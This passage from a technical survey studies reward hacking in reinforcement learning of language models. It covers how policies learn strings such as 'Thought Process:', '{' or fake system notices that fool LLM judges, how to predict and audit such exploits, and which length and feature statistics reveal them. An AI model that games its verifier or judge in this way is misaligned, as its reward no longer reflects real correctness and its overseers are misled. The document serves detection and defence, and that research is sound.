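gives step 89, with a 90% window from about 48 to 165. Doubling the propensity to 4% moves the estimate to step 43. The window is wide, so the formula is better suited to choosing how often to check a run than to predicting a particular step.

The equation from *Rate or Fate?* leads to a similar rule. While the share x is small, it grows at a rate proportional to x², so the time it takes to reach a given larger share is roughly proportional to the inverse of its starting value. Under ordinary exponential growth, the delay would depend only on the logarithm of the starting share. Lyu and colleagues tried a formula of that kind, and it tracked the onset step somewhat less closely than exposure did (a rank correlation of 0.73, against 0.84 in absolute value for exposure). This is weak evidence for the x² term because there were only 14 onsets to compare.

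### Why the exploits took hold only on hard questions

None of the seeded runs on easy questions led to an exploit, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of questions, the policy learned an exploit on the hard set but not the easy set, and the reverse happened in none.

The group average explains much of this. In a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

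√(7(1 − m) / (8m))

where m is the share of the group that the verifier accepts. (The 7/8 appears because the software used here divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the variance. Without it, as in the formula for GRPO given earlier, the values are 7% higher.) If the exploit is the only accepted answer, m is 1/8 and its advantage is 2.47. If five ordinary answers pass as well, m is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54.

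The starting model had solved each hard question once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers on the hard set and 61–67% on the easy set. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard questions as on easy ones. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both sets, 14.7% of the time on average, so a difference in the FPR can't explain the result.

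An exploit also loses ground whenever the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts a pattern with probability F, the pattern's expected advantage is proportional to

(F − m) / √(m(1 − m))

which is positive only when F exceeds m. With F = 0.6, the formula gives 1.0 when m is 0.20 and −0.08 when m is 0.64. The exploit is in effect competing with ordinary attempts at the same question. On an easy question, an attempt to solve it earns a reward more reliably than the exploit does, so training discourages the exploit. Multiplying this expected advantage by propensity gave a better score than exposure at separating exploited from unexploited patterns (0.993 compared with 0.974), mostly because it gave low scores to the patterns that stayed flat on easy questions.

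The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so they differed in more than difficulty. But the gap in advantage was about the same among questions from a single source. The gap would also remain in Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An accepted answer there would get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard questions and between 0.33 and 0.39 on easy ones.

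Starting propensity therefore can't determine the onset step by itself. *SimHack* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 325 runs on coding tasks. The same pattern and verifier can be harmless on one dataset and come to dominate a run on a harder one.

### A smaller dose, and later takeovers

In the main runs, exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern while either the FPR or propensity favoured the other, and they recorded their predictions before training.

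| Higher-exposure pattern | Other pattern | FPRs | Exposures | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset | Onset of other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Claim of proof | 0.61, 0.90 | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Appeal to authority | Claim of proof | 0.61, 0.90 | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| "{" | "Thought process:" | 0.69, 0.86 | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
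| "{" | "Thought process:" | 0.69, 0.86 | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Claim of proof | Fake system notice | 0.90, 0.30 | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
| Claim of proof | Fake system notice | 0.90, 0.30 | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

The higher-exposure pattern came first in all six. Predictions from the FPR alone would have been wrong in the first four, and predictions from propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two. Every onset fell in the first half of its window because these exploits gathered rewards faster than those in the main runs.

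In three of the runs, the other pattern later replaced the first one. Its exposure at the start was between 0.89 and 1.46, below the level that any first exploit needed. On hard questions the verifier initially accepted about 21% of answers, so "{", with an FPR of 0.69, was well above average. Once "{" filled most groups, the average approached 0.69 and "{" stopped gaining. "Thought process:", with an FPR of 0.86, was still above average and kept growing. On a reward curve, such a takeover would presumably appear as a second, smaller rise.

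A takeover also requires the policy to keep sampling the second pattern. In the first run in the table, the claim of proof had the higher FPR but had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so the first exploit remained. The exploit also changed in coding runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), but the first version failed and faded before a later one succeeded.

#### Blocking one pattern

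If a rule is added to reject one exploit, the policy may learn another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with one pattern blocked by such a rule. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before, because the blocked one had never been the most exposed. In the other two they blocked the original first exploit, and a different pattern reached onset only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

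Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the FPR predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge was already accepting 26% of all answers, so the notice had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt and its frequency stayed flat.

### Auditing a verifier and policy before training

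Exposure can be estimated before any reinforcement learning, with four measurements or calculations:

1. Choose a specific string for each known pattern and measure how often the verifier accepts it. Family averages are too coarse, since a string's FPR can differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.
2. Sample the starting policy on questions from the training set and count how often each pattern appears.
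3. Multiply the two rates by each other and by the number of answers per step.
4. Compare each pattern's FPR with the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. A pattern at or below that share is unlikely to grow at first.

Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for the second step, about 5% of the answers in one of their training runs. At their batch size, a pattern with an exposure of 1.92 would appear at least 30 times in such a sample, so every pattern that could have come first was easy to find. A pattern that never appeared in the sample would have an exposure of at most 0.19.

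The audit measures only the patterns someone thought to include. Its results also depend on the policy, the questions and the verifier's exact prompt, so it has to be repeated when any of these changes. A larger or newer verifier isn't necessarily safe. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, rejected nearly every string in the study but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems.

#### How far the study's evidence goes

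The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The main seeded runs shared only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Exploits were more common at higher doses, as expected, but the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The seeding is the main limit on how far the results apply. Without it, only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 families. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any first exploit. Consistent with this, the three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which of several available exploits comes to dominate, but not how a policy that hardly ever produces exploits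 comes to produce them regularly.

Huang and colleagues saw exploits emerge without any seeding, possibly in part because their batches were larger. At a rate of 19 exploits in 174,760 answers, each of their batches of 8,192 would contain about one exploit, while a run with batches of 256 would produce about one every 36 steps. But their policy was a different model, which may have been more prone to exploits, and a single answer has less effect on an update averaged over 8,192.

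An audit can also find errors that never spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task before training and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed stronger ones. These counts correlated strongly with where false positives later earned reward (rank correlation 0.80). The errors were the task-specific kind described earlier. The untrained models had already produced the same wrong programs, and the share of these errors didn't grow even when training was extended from 400 to 800 steps.

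### When exploits displace correct answers

An exploit displaces attempts that often fail because the verifier accepts it more often. When the verifier accepts both an exploit and a correct solution every time, the two get the same advantage in any group, so their acceptance rates don't show whether one will displace the other. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for this case. As before, q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

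The condition concerns the policy's weights. For correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, let C, E and R be the directions in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of each group's probability fastest. The share q grows when

(E − C)·(C − R) + q·‖E − C‖² > 0

The first term, which the paper calls leakage, measures a side effect of moving the policy away from rejected answers and towards correct ones. The term is positive if this change favours exploits even more than correct answers, and negative if it favours correct answers more, in which case it holds exploits back.

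The second term, hack bias, can't be negative. As q grows, exploits make up more of the rewarded answers and influence the update more, so hack bias grows too. If the directions stay fixed, a larger q makes further growth of q more likely. But the directions change during training, so the condition can fail at one step and hold at a later one.

A small simulation by Moya and colleagues illustrates the threshold. At the start, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q, so exploits gained on correct answers only if q was above 0.25. With q at 0.1, reward and accuracy both rose. At 0.3, both rose at first, then accuracy fell while reward kept rising. At 0.5, accuracy fell from the start. The researchers then changed only the features of the rejected answers, which lowered leakage to −3, and accuracy no longer fell in the run that started with q at 0.3. Rejected answers can therefore affect whether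 exploits spread, even though they earn no reward, because they help determine the direction in which learning moves the policy.

#### A test with GRPO

To check the prediction on a language model, the researchers had Qwen2-0.5B replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit result. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned a reward. The researchers created the starting policy by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

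Training ran for 20 rounds with 16 answers in each. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, the results on test questions were:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs moved in the same direction. A second starting mixture gave a similar result. Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Copied hints almost completely replaced correct solutions, even though the verifier never rated a copied hint above a correct solution.

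The test covers only the end of a takeover, because copied hints already made up 39% of answers at the start. That high starting share also explains how 320 sampled answers could be enough. The verifier was a simple program. The theory assumes that training follows the exact gradient, but the GRPO runs used sampled gradients, so they suggest that the effect persists without that assumption.

The training record limits corrections as well as monitors. Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer exploits without a loss of correct answers. They then added outside information by checking a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness, and used it to adjust each update so that the discovered exploits became less likely. This took an average of 72 correctness labels per run. In runs that started from the same policy as those in the table,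 correctness rose to 95.2% and exploits fell to 4.4% of answers. The labels in these runs were always right, whereas a second language model would sometimes mislabel answers.

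## Sudden collapse of response length

Many exploits are far shorter than the solutions they replace, so when one becomes dominant during a training run, the average response length can fall from hundreds of tokens to a handful. The drop is easy to see and measure, but by the time it is obvious, exploits already make up a large share of the answers. In the digit-substitution test by Moya and colleagues, however, a copied hint was as long as a correct answer, so response length did not show that the model had switched to copying.

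### Why the answers become short

With a sound verifier, writing out the reasoning raises the expected reward because it makes a correct final answer more likely, even though the usual reward doesn't depend on length. Once the verifier accepts an opening phrase alone, the hundreds of tokens that used to follow it add no reward. They can even lower it, because a finished solution ends in a result that the verifier can compare with the reference answer and reject.

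The policy is also much more likely to repeat a short string than a long derivation, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 5-token string comes up 59% of the time, while a particular 400-token derivation has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Rewarded derivations therefore differ from one another, while every rewarded copy of the short string raises the same few token probabilities. If the policy already starts many solutions with the phrase that fools the verifier, it mainly has to learn to stop after that phrase.

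The original GRPO objective strengthens this effect because it averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers. For the same advantage, each token of a 5-token exploit therefore has 80 times the weight of a token in a 400-token solution. Dr. GRPO drops the division by length and DAPO weights all tokens equally, so neither gives tokens in short answers extra weight.

### The run that ended in "Thought Process:"

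Zhao and colleagues began studying how LLM judges are fooled because one of their own training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained base model, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The run made one pass over 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a dataset drawn from the web, using REINFORCE with normalized rewards, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

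The average response length dropped sharply during training to fewer than 30 tokens, while KL divergence surged. The curves looked quite different in a run that didn't collapse. The paper plots the drop, but its text doesn't give the step at which it happened. If the batch size of 128 is measured in questions, as is normal in the training software used, the run lasted only about 234 steps.

The researchers then gave the finished model 5,000 other questions from the same collection. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them, "Let's solve this problem step by step." to 3.00%, and one of eleven similar phrases to another 1.98%. None of these thirteen phrases contains an answer, yet the judge put the model's accuracy at about 90%. Even if the remaining 0.76% of replies had all run to 1,024 tokens, they would have added only about eight tokens to the average response length.

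The judge's verdicts alone don't explain why the policy settled on this phrase. In later tests on five benchmarks, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions and the single word "Solution" on 69% to 91%. "Solution" is also shorter, yet it isn't among the thirteen replies. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that a pattern's chance of taking over depends on how often the policy already produces it as well as on the verifier's FPR. Because the judge rejects some of these replies, the reward need not approach 1.0 in a fully collapsed run. With this judge it would have levelled off near 0.9, which could be mistaken for the score of a very good policy.

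#### Why KL divergence surged

KL divergence rises when the policy does something that its starting model rarely did, such as writing "Thought Process:" and stopping. Suppose the starting model gave this answer once in 1,000 times and the trained policy always gives it. The divergence over the whole answer is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The answer has about four tokens, including the end token, so the average is about 1.7 nats per token.

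A policy that still writes 400-token solutions and has drifted by 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 4 nats. When it switches to the exploit, the per-token divergence rises about 170-fold, but the total less than doubles. Much of the per-token surge therefore comes from dividing by fewer tokens.

The same example suggests why the penalty on drift didn't prevent the collapse. At the weight used in this run, 0.01, the penalty for the whole answer would reduce the exploit's reward by about 0.07, compared with an average reward of about 0.9.

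*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on scores from a language-model judge and found the same link between length and drift. Across 37 configurations, final KL divergence was higher when answers had shortened more by the end of training (a correlation of −0.75 between final KL divergence and the ratio of final to initial length). A fall in length and a rise in KL divergence at the same step therefore usually reflect one change in the policy, so seeing both adds little evidence beyond seeing one.

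### A collapse caused by one training example

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives step-by-step figures for a collapse of the same shape. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single geometry problem, repeated throughout the run. The average answer fell from 510.7 tokens at step 1 to 45.7 at step 58, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps.

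The verifier compared each final answer with the reference answer, 40, without using a language model, and it made no mistakes. The policy learned to write a boxed "40" without any working because of the training example. The starting model rarely solved the problem by reasoning, so a lucky guess was one of the few correct answers in its group and got a large advantage. Every batch contained the same problem, so the same guess was always right.

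In such a run, verifier reward and checked accuracy agree perfectly on the training problem, and the damage appears only on other questions:

| Benchmark | Accuracy at step 1 | Accuracy at step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| Math 500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Response length fell before these scores did, so the paper recommends it as an early indicator of collapse. The reward would have been a poor indicator. In seven of ten runs, each trained on a single hard problem, the reward rose to at least 0.98, near its maximum. Those seven runs then scored between 48.0% and 71.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 64.0% before training.

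Length may not fall before accuracy in a run with a fooled judge. Here the policy presumably learned the shortcut on its one problem first and applied it to other questions later, which would delay the drop on the benchmarks. A bare number can also be correct, so accuracy fell by only 26% to 36% of its starting value while length fell by 91%. If an exploit that is never correct, such as "Thought Process:", replaces ordinary answers whether or not they were correct, average length and checked accuracy on the same answers fall almost in proportion, and the length curve gives no earlier warning. Its advantage is that every run records it at every step, whereas checked accuracy is often available only for occasional checkpoints.

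### What the average hides

A small calculation shows how late the average reacts. Suppose ordinary answers average 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 200, and exploits have 5 tokens. If s is the exploit share, the average length is

400·(1 − s) + 5·s = 400 − 395·s

The table gives four other statistics. The median and the 1st percentile are calculated by assuming that the lengths of ordinary answers follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few answers are much longer than the rest.

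| Exploit share | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 1st percentile | Answers under 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 358 | 200 | 119 | 0% |
| 2% | 392 | 353 | 206 | 5 | 2% |
| 5% | 380 | 347 | 213 | 5 | 5% |
| 25% | 301 | 292 | 243 | 5 | 25% |
| 60% | 163 | 5 | 231 | 5 | 60% |
| 95% | 25 | 5 | 97 | 5 | 95% |

At an exploit share of 5%, the mean response length has dropped by only 20 tokens. With 256 independent answers per step, chance alone typically moves the mean by about 12 tokens. But answers to the same question tend to have similar lengths, which makes the fluctuation larger. If half the variation in length comes from differences between questions, and the step contains four answers to each of 64 questions, the mean also typically fluctuates by about 20 tokens, so nobody would notice the drop in the curve.

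Larger batches reduce the noise in mean response length but not the effect of slow trends. Ordinary answers often change in length as the policy improves. If they grow from 400 to 421 tokens while very short exploits reach 5% of responses, the mean is still 400.

The fall looks abrupt because it follows the slow start described in the previous section. As the exploit share climbs from 1% to 10% in this example, the mean response length falls from 396 to about 360 tokens. It then falls to about 44 tokens as the share climbs to 90%, which takes about a third as long.

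#### Which length statistic to log

The most useful metric to track alongside mean response length is the share of answers below a fixed, short length. In the example, the share of answers under 20 tokens rises from 0 to 5% while the mean is still within its usual range, and it keeps matching the exploit share exactly. It can also reveal an exploit when only a few answers use it. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 is that short, a step of 256 answers would contain three or more by chance only about once in 430 steps. An exploit share of 1% would produce two or three in a typical step.

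The other statistics in the table are less helpful:

- The median falls by only 11 tokens while exploits climb to 5% of answers, and once they pass half it stays at 5 whatever their share.
- The 1st percentile reacts early, but it stays at 5 whether exploits make up 2% of answers or 95%.
- The standard deviation rises while both kinds of answer are common and falls again once exploits dominate, so one value can correspond to two very different states.

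*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) illustrates another difficulty with the standard deviation, which is hard to interpret without the mean because shorter answers usually vary less in absolute terms. Its experiments with test-time reinforcement learning compared runs with and without a bonus for varied answer lengths. Without the bonus, the mean length fell to around 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation to 600–800. With it, the mean reached 1,500–2,500 and the standard deviation 1,200–1,400. The paper takes the smaller spread as a sign that the answers had become alike. Relative to the mean, however, the spread without the bonus was about 0.6 to 0.8, which is within the range of about 0.5 to 0.9 that is possible for the runs with it.

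The threshold has to suit the task. A 20-token threshold works for 400-token solutions, but it would flag many good answers to multiple-choice questions. One can choose a better threshold by sampling answers from the starting policy and finding a length that hardly any of them fall below.

Counting accepted and rejected short answers separately makes the statistic more specific. Some answers are short because the policy happened to stop early, and if the verifier rejects them, training discourages them and they do no harm. A growing share of short answers that the verifier accepts is much more suspicious, and at first there are few enough to read in a minute.

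Even that share doesn't prove that the verifier was fooled. Length also collapsed in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), where guessing a label got as much reward as reasoning about it, and in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), where bare digits satisfied a format reward. A statistic for short answers can also miss exploits, since the random character strings that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier could be long.

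### Rubric judges and a fall to one token

Response length collapsed even further in a more recent run with a language-model judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark. The judge marked each answer against a rubric of weighted criteria, and the weighted sum set the reward. They used GRPO with 960 answers per step and no effective penalty on drift.

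With LFM2 24B as judge, responses from the smallest policy (1.7 billion parameters) averaged 808 tokens at step 9 and about one token by step 49. Three stronger models independently scored the policies. On a mixture of hard and easier questions, this policy's score fell from 0.29 before training to 0.03 after.

On hard questions, the judge, LFM2 24B, agreed with the stronger models on only 52% of criteria. The policy therefore lost little reward by leaving out a good answer, which scored only slightly higher than a bad one. Purely random marks would favour neither long nor short answers on average, so the steady fall in response length suggests that the judge's errors favoured short ones. But the researchers did not test specifically for reward hacking, and nobody has shown that this judge systematically rewarded one-token answers.

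The outcome depended on more than the judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with LFM2 24B as the judge scored 0.34 on the mixed questions, about the same as the 0.33 it scored before training. When Plesner and colleagues trained the larger policy on financial questions, its answers grew towards the 5,000-token limit with every judge, including LFM2 24B.

A policy can also fail without a collapse in length, so watching only for a sudden drop can miss the failure. In one run, the judge was Qwen3 8B, which agreed with the stronger models on 77% of criteria, and the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on hard medical questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Response length grew slowly or hardly at all during training, and the researchers didn't find the cause.

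## Exploits that lengthen, reformat or pad answers

Many wrong answers that fool a verifier are as long as correct ones, or longer, so a level or rising length curve does not rule out exploitation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from step 57 of a run with Qwen2.5-7B as judge. The policy had to find how many pictures three people had drawn in total. It added 5, 8 and 28 and gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The solution otherwise looks like a correct one, and the judge accepted it.

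Other exploits make answers longer. Policies in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) exploited a 3-billion-parameter judge with rambling replies that repeated earlier parts of the conversation. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards. Extra length doesn't prove that a policy exploited the judge, because a policy may also write more when it reasons more. It helps to know what the policy added and whether the verifier also rewards it in wrong answers.

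### A layout that fooled GPT-4o

*When the Judge Gets Played*, an April 2026 blog post by Jinyan Su, describes an exploit found by accident. Su was comparing four reward mixtures on four models, in 16 GRPO runs. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, using the grading prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions.

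Su also tested the policies on 150 SimpleQA questions that were not part of training, again with GPT-4o as judge. The HotpotQA run's SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps it climbed to about 95%, while its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed this rise, including those that trained the other three models on HotpotQA alone.

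A jump on unseen questions usually suggests that a policy has learned something general. To check, Su searched the answers for the reference answer or its significant words. At the end of training, the results were:

| Policy | Test | Judged correct | Contained the reference | Judged correct without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% of those judged correct |
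| After training on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% of those judged correct |
| After training on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 16.0% | 74% of those judged correct |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o accepted 8 of 150 answers before training and 47 afterwards, but the policy had not learned more facts. A word search found the reference in 12 answers before training and 10 afterwards. This check is crude because it misses correct answers in other words and passes wrong answers that happen to mention the reference.

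The curves reach about 95% on both tests, but the table gives 31.3% and 50.7%. Su calls the table a cleaner snapshot from the end of training but doesn't explain the difference, which is far too large to be chance in a sample of 150. Both sets of figures show a large false gain, but its size is uncertain. The evidence also comes from a single run, reported in a blog post without peer review.

GPT-4o's errors were systematic rather than random. When it graded the same answers five more times, it accepted an average of 33.1% on SimpleQA and 50.3% on HotpotQA, with standard deviations of about one percentage point. Between 95% and 97% of answers got the same grade all five times.

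On HotpotQA, 59% of the answers contained section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a made-up section called "Key context", compared with at most 13%. The answers had also become much longer, so an alarm for a collapse in length would not have gone off.

#### The reformatting test

To see whether layout alone could change the verdicts, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, then graded them again. Su repeated the test using GPT-5 for the rewriting. The table gives the percentage judged correct.

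| Policy | Test | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

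Rewriting by GPT-4o raised the other policies' scores by 7 to 17 points. Su argues that the exploiting policy gained little because it already used the layout GPT-4o favours. Three of the exploiting policy's four results fit that explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, almost as much as the others' did.

Layout probably explains only part of the false gain. With headings and bullet points added, the other policies scored at most 22% on SimpleQA, compared with 31.3% for the exploiting policy. The invented context may explain some of the rest. The rewriting models may also have corrected a few answers by mistake, and Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference.

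Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one for checking only whether two answers are equivalent, and saw no further exploits. This is weak evidence for the new prompt, because only one of the four HotpotQA-only runs had produced the exploit with the old one. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which also used GPT-4o and the SimpleQA prompt in training, warns that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers. In Su's run, GPT-4o itself accepted wrong answers that had grown longer and more elaborate.

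### Padding that leaves the word count unchanged

A policy can also pad its answers with irrelevant content without making them longer. In the access-control task that Arunkumar and colleagues built, the policy explained in two to four sentences why a program had allowed or blocked a request. Software scored each explanation exactly, using two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the cited features that matter to the decision. Recall (R) measures how fully the explanation covers a minimal set of features that is enough to settle the decision. The exact score is

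2PR / (P + R)

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough, so citing every feature always satisfied it. An explanation from step 150 cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 0.375, so its exact score was 0.55, but the verifier gave it 1.00.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven kinds of faulty verifier and also gave every answer an exact score. The table shows some of the runs. Feature and word counts are averages over the first and last 20 steps, and the exact scores come from the 96 held-out cases. The policy scored 0.731 before this training.

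| What the training verifier did | Final verifier reward | Final exact score | Features cited | Words | Steps without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the exact score (control) | 0.932 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 | 11 of 150 |
| Checked only for enough features | 1.000 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 | 68 |
| Same, second seed | 0.988 | 0.639 | 5.1 → 8.6 | 68 → 58 | 51 |
| Measured recall only | 1.000 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 | 75 |
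| Checked only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 | 137 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 71 → 51 | 0 |
| Used rules with one missing | 0.619 | 0.875 | 5.0 → 3.3 | 62 → 41 | 16 |
| Had a language model identify the features | 1.000 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 70 → 51 | 26 |

The word count fell in every row, by about as much in the exploited runs as in the control, but the number of cited features rose above seven in the exploited runs. With the verifier that checked only whether an answer cited enough features, this number separated from those in all the other runs within the first third of training. A smaller rise is harder to interpret. In one run with a verifier that confused similar features, the number of cited features rose from 4.0 to 5.4, but the final exact score, 0.806, was only a little below the control's.

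Arunkumar and colleagues describe four patterns of outcome:

- Exploitation occurred when the verifier ignored irrelevant features. The policy cited more and more of them, verifier reward approached its maximum, and the exact score fell.
- Starvation occurred when the verifier checked only the decision. Almost every answer stated the right decision, so nearly all groups were uniform. The policy received almost no training signal and its explanations drifted.
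- Dilution occurred when random errors affected the verdicts. The policy learned less, or got worse, and the verifier reward was lower than the exact score.
- Some verifiers did no clear harm. The one with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, but it ranked explanations nearly correctly, and GRPO mostly depends on rankings within a group.

Verifier reward alone would have been a poor way to choose between these policies, because one of the worst received 1.000 and one that ended within the range of the two controls received 0.619.

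### Auditing the ranking before training

The researchers could largely predict these patterns by testing the verifiers on prepared explanations, without running a policy. They wrote explanations for 60 requests, controlling exactly which features each one cited. Some explanations were faithful. Others left out half of the relevant features, cited all ten features, cited only irrelevant ones, gave a decision with no explanation, or gave the wrong decision.

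The main result of this audit is the *selection error*, the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score when their exact scores differ. Ties count as half. A perfect ranking gives 0 and guessing gives 0.5. The audit also records the signed gap, which is the average of the verifier's score minus the exact score. The gap is positive when the verifier's scores are too high on average.

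After the first set of runs, the researchers fitted a formula for the loss in exact score relative to the controls:

loss ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that produced an update, which a short pilot run can estimate. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Applying the formula to six of the runs gives:

| Training verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Share of steps with an update | Fitted loss | Actual loss |
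|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked only for enough features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.547 | 0.207 | 0.204 |
| Measured recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| Checked only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| Misread features 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 1.000 | 0.148 | 0.193 |
| Used rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.893 | 0.045 | −0.003 |
| Used a language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

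The recall-only verifier and the one that misread features had almost the same selection error, but their signed gaps had opposite signs. The recall-only verifier overrated padded explanations, so the policy could learn to pad. The other verifier's misreadings were random and followed no pattern that the policy could exploit.

A large gap between the verifier's score and the exact score at the start of training does not always lead to an exploit. At step 0, the language-model verifier scored the policy's answers at 0.884, compared with an exact score of 0.731. The researchers expected an exploit, but the verifier's selection error was low and the policy finished level with the controls. This result comes from only one run, and the verifier only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is easier than judging a whole solution.

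#### What the replication confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training software and ran it in eight more configurations. The changes included using two different models in the 4-billion-parameter class. They recorded most of their predictions beforehand. The verifier that checked only whether an answer cited enough features caused a loss in all ten of its new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. All ten runs ended with more cited features than the control. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, but the estimate of how much more was very imprecise.

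The amount of damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. In the first new configuration, the fitted formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers tested several technical explanations, but none accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore help predict which kind of failure to watch for, but not how much it will reduce accuracy.

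Padding can also appear before it does measurable harm. With Phi-3.5-mini as the policy, the loss after 150 steps was 0.017, well within the margin of error, but the policy cited about one more feature than its control. When training started from a better-trained version of the same model, the loss was 0.087.

Even an exact check can hide padding if it combines several qualities into one number. Among the trained policies tested on real access-control rules, the padding policy had the highest combined score, 0.779, because it cited nearly every relevant feature. Its precision was 0.702, practically tied for the lowest. The differences in combined score were within the margin of error, but anyone choosing a checkpoint by that score would have picked the padding policy. Plotting precision and recall separately would have revealed the padding.

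### Longer answers that satisfy more criteria

Answers can get longer in both good and bad runs, as they did in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and rewarded answers using a rubric for each question. A typical criterion is that the answer lists at least three symptoms of a disease. The reference panel described earlier consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different companies.

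To measure what the policy was currently learning, the researchers calculated an *exploitation rate* every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training verifier marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one:

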